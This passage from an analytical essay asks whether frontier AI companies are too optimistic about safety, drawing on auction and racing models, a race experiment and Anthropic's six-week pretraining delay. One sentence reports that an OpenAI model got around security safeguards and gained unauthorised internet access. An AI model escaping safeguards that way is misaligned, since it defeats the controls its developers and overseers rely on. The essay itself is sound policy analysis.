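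These interviewees were optimistic about what AI could do but not about its safety. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. An academic who doubts that AI can improve itself has less reason to fear it, so the sorting that draws technical optimists to frontier companies may also draw people who take the danger seriously. The interviews cannot establish how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some of those came through personal recommendations.

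A better study would ask current employees, former employees and people who had turned down jobs at the same companies to estimate the danger. It would also ask how much safer they thought the company was than its rivals. Even then, the average opinion among employees might differ from that of the few executives who decide whether to train and release the next model. The unilateralist's curse depends on those executives' judgment, and the only evidence of that judgment is what they say in public and what they do.

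## Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

Researchers know little about what the heads of AI companies privately believe, so much of the argument about them rests on comparisons with other industries. The table compares seven conditions that affect whether optimists win and whether anyone corrects them.

| Condition | Oil leases | New businesses | Transport megaprojects | Drug development | Frontier AI |
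|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Usually fewer than six bidders per tract | Many thousands | A few promoters and one government | Many companies, mostly with different drugs | A handful of companies |
| Common value? | Nearly | Mostly not, because skill matters | Yes, for the public | Partly | Partly for profit, largely for catastrophe |
| Correlation of errors | Low for tracts, high for oil prices | Unknown | Some, from shared methods | Some, from shared optimism | Probably high |
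| Speed of feedback | 5–10 years | A few years | After construction | After each trial phase | Months for abilities, years for profit, too late for catastrophe |
| Do losers exit? | Not always | Often | No | Some small companies do | Perhaps after financial losses |
| Who bears the loss? | The company | The founder and lenders | Taxpayers | Investors and trial patients | Investors and possibly everyone |
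| Who can stop a project? | The company | The founder or a lender | The government | The company, investors or a regulator | Mainly the developer |

The number of frontier AI developers is closest to the number of bidders in an oil auction. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), five developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Adding the leading Chinese companies might bring the total to about ten. If errors are independent, the highest of five to ten estimates is too high by 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations on average.

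An oil company that values a tract far more than its rivals do has probably made a mistake. In AI, the profit from leading depends on a company's own staff, chips and customers, so the company that expects the most profit may be the one best able to earn it. The harm from a catastrophe is closer to a common value, since it would hurt every developer. But a company that takes better precautions than the others may be right to think its own system less dangerous.

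AI developers' errors are probably more closely correlated than those of oil companies, which judged each tract largely independently. AI researchers change employers and read the same papers, and Amodei (2026) hopes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. However, companies keep their newest models private for a time, and nobody has measured how closely developers' errors are correlated.

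Developers quickly learn how well a new model does on tests, and they can also learn from small safety failures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such warnings will not deter companies from racing, because the winner's prize stays the same. OpenAI's delay shows that a warning can at least interrupt one company's work.

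Bankruptcy can remove companies that were too optimistic about profit, as it does with start-up founders and bidders in laboratory auctions, but it does not remove those that were too optimistic about safety. A company that underestimates the danger may even be more likely to survive, because it spends less on precautions.

Investors will bear the financial losses, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people who never invested. Taxpayers are in a similar position when a railway performs worse than forecast, though they can vote out the government that approved it.

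Drug companies need a regulator's permission to test and sell a drug, while the White House Accord provides for safety audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also face legal trouble. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes an antitrust suit claiming that such an agreement could harm paying subscribers. The US government had a similar worry about oil companies in 1975, when it banned the largest producers from bidding together.

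### Reasons to expect the same problem in AI

Bidders in laboratory auctions learned to allow for the winner's curse only after many rounds, and only if they had enough cash to survive their early losses. A frontier developer trains far fewer models, each different from the last, and might not survive its worst mistake.

A good record is also weak evidence of good judgment. If each new model carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have a 60% chance of releasing ten models without a catastrophe. Its managers might then credit their precautions for a result that was due to luck.

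Calculation is a poor substitute for experience. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists were using the right model. The designers of a later hydrogen bomb wrongly treated one form of lithium as nearly inert, and the explosion was 2.5 times as powerful as they had calculated. They could correct that mistake before the next test, which would have been impossible if the atmosphere had ignited.

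The harm to outsiders also weakens the usual defence of optimistic founders, which assumes that they bear most of their own losses. A dangerous AI system could harm people who would have refused the risk, and a single developer can impose that risk on everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

### Reasons to doubt it

Shared information makes the boldest developer less of an outlier. If five developers could each release a moderately harmful system whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, the chance that at least one does so is 58% when their errors are independent and about 26% when their errors have a correlation of 0.9. A single developer would have a 16% chance of releasing it. Most of the 26% risk comes from mistakes the developers share, so restraining only the boldest one would do little to reduce it.

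Many developers also talk openly about the danger, unlike railway promoters who hid the likely cost, but they can still be too optimistic about their ability to control it. Amodei writes that he once wondered whether to work in AI. Part of his answer was that the size of the risks depends on how people build the technology, and he believes the right choices can make them "very small". Someone who doubted this would have had more reason to stay out of the field. This kind of optimism could distinguish people who found AI companies from people who don't, though one founder's account is not enough evidence that it does.

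The need for capital keeps most optimists out. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Excess entry by small firms, which often start with about $20,000, is therefore a poor guide to frontier AI. But investors do not necessarily restrain the companies they fund, as Guedj and Scharfstein's study of cash-rich young drug companies shows.

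The most serious objection is that the evidence from other industries is mostly about money. We can't use oil companies' bids or founders' forecasts to work out how much to discount a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk. The mathematics of selection on error applies to any noisy estimate, including one about safety. But to calculate the size of the error in AI, we would need to know how much developers' estimates vary and how closely their errors are related.

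### Taking risks without optimism

Competition could lead companies to take the same risks even if they all judged the danger correctly. Polborn's model shows how. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology, x. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in competition, but a catastrophe will strike everyone if any player goes beyond an unknown limit. All players agree on F(m), the probability of a catastrophe when the loosest choice is m. A player's expected payoff is

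[1 − F(m)] × π × xᵅ / (sum of all players' xᵅ) − F(m).

Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth π. The number α measures how much an advantage matters. In a contest between two players, the player whose restrictions are 10% looser has a 57% chance of winning if α is 3 and 95% if α is 30.

The danger depends only on the loosest player's restrictions, so a stricter player can relax hers to that level without adding to the danger. Doing so improves her chance of winning, so in equilibrium all players are equally loose. The player with the highest π, who has the most to gain from going further, determines how loose they are. Polborn calls this player the most reckless. She wants the prize more than the others do but has the same view of the danger.

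Polborn also works out an example in which the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. For N players, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)].

The table applies this formula to a prize worth a tenth as much to the winner as avoiding a catastrophe.

| Number of players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
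|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

A single developer in this example would take no risk, since it would win the prize anyway. With two developers and a decisive advantage, both accept a 42% chance of disaster, and if they survive, each has an even chance of winning a much smaller prize. A worse equilibrium also always exists, in which every developer drops all restrictions because the others have.

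*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls conditions a "suicide region" when companies deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose a company can spend $20 billion to deploy a system that will earn it $100 billion unless there is a catastrophe. A catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening and would cost the company $1 trillion, so deploying loses $250 billion on average. But if a rival will otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system, waiting loses $300 billion on average, which makes the company $50 billion better off deploying.

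If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the company's expected loss is $2,950 billion if it deploys and $3,000 billion if it waits, so deploying is still better by $50 billion. Increasing the shared loss doesn't change the decision, because it makes both choices worse by the same amount. Sharing the prize can change it. If both companies get half of the $100 billion whoever deploys, waiting is $20 billion better because the company avoids the cost of deploying. A penalty that only the deploying company pays can also make waiting the better choice, although nobody could collect it after an extinction.

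The argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. If the danger is low enough, both companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. If the danger is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a company in the lead can reduce the danger to itself by pausing. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before its rival responds.

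Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise find that two countries can cooperate more stably when they think the risks exceed the advantage of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes the different result to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race, while the suicide region concerns a race already under way. If holding back can reduce the danger, beliefs about it matter again, and two companies that underrate it may race when two realistic companies would slow down.

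Companies can also be too optimistic about the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all important mental work. A company that overrates the prize or underrates the danger will behave like the most reckless player in Polborn's model, whom the other players match even if their own estimates are accurate. One company's optimism can therefore make its competitors more reckless too.

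We could separate the two explanations by offering every company an enforceable limit that also binds its rivals. A company that races only out of fear of its rivals should welcome the limit, while one that thinks the danger is small should see less need for it. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, which fits the competitive explanation. However, leading companies may also want limits that protect them from newcomers, and endorsing a slowdown is easier than accepting a binding rule.

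### Do more competitors increase the danger?

In Polborn's model, two competitors are the worst case, provided nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With more players, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to win a player the contest, but causing a catastrophe is just as bad for that player. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reached a different result a year later in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies rises, each spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe increases.

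When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if anyone achieves AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Below the critical number, giving companies more resources can make them safer, because they can then pursue both speed and safety.

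Gan also finds that more companies make each one race harder, if the total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of companies. Each company adds to a risk that threatens the whole industry, but counts only the threat to its own stake, which becomes a smaller share of the total as more companies join. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a player mostly stands to lose its own survival, and that loss does not shrink when others join.

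The effect of another competitor therefore depends partly on whether executives mainly fear losing profits or losing their lives. It also depends on whether companies' mistakes are independent. In Polborn's model, all players face the same unknown limit, so another equally careful company adds no danger. But if each company can make its own mistake, every new one adds another chance of disaster. Frontier AI probably has both kinds of risk, so Polborn's result only weakly supports encouraging more companies to enter.

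### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the points a player earned in each round.

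| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The player who finished ahead won 100 points, or shared them in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finished behind kept the points from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

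Some Unsafe choices made sense even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, she would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. If she chose Unsafe every time, she could expect only 12. The players knew the odds, so someone who took a risk did not necessarily underestimate it.

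Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no clear difference. Players' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players from the second round onwards. In their fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival had done so.

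There is weaker evidence that falling behind also made players more likely to choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out players' first choices. When she had just chosen Unsafe and her rival had chosen Safe, being behind slightly lowered her estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

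The experiment supports the idea that people take risks in response to rivals. It cannot test the suicide region, because a setback hurt only the winner, or show how people behave when they disagree about the danger. Pham and colleagues ran a version of the game with AI models as players and found no consistent change in how often the models chose Unsafe as the number of players rose from three to five. Some of the models could recall the rules but lost track of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

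### Does a cautious leader change the outcome?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and will extend the delay if the model does not meet the company's standards, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report.

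The six-week delay was long by the standards of the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably slightly too low. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its researchers can continue other work in the meantime.

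Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates how much these waiting periods would delay two milestones if companies used them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
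|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. While they wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. These forecasts are uncertain, but in all of them a short wait repeated for every model delays superintelligence by longer than one six-week delay does.

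Two or three days is too little time for governments or safety researchers to do much more. But that figure covers only the delay in dangerous AI's arrival, and Anthropic also hopes to make its next model safer. If its employees use the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, the benefit could be much larger than that of the delay alone. The fix would mostly affect Anthropic's own models, unless other companies copied it.

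Gan's model suggests that more safety work may not be enough without a slower pace. In his illustrative case, three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising every company's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to 54%. A shared limit on capability research lowers it to 4% by stretching the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75%, so they compare the two policies in one scenario rather than estimate the actual danger.

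A cautious leader could also get its rivals to slow down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should do so if one company credibly commits to moving more carefully. Gan finds that they slow down only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In Polborn's model, caution helps only if the loosest company adopts it, so a company that tightens its restrictions while its rivals stay loose reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

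Anthropic's delay does not yet show which of these models is closest to the truth. Neither OpenAI's proposals nor its own delay shows that it slowed down because Anthropic did. It published its proposals for limiting superintelligence on the same day, but its September delay came first and followed its own security failure. A leader's delay might also slow companies that copy its models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from or steal.

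Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic races to set an example, it encourages others to race too. The delay does little to resolve this dispute, because both its benefit to safety practices and Anthropic's earlier effect on the pace of the race are hard to measure.

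Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time developers need. Amodei thinks they can build AI safely if they slow down enough to take care. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, even a company cautious enough to delay its own model may be too optimistic about safety.
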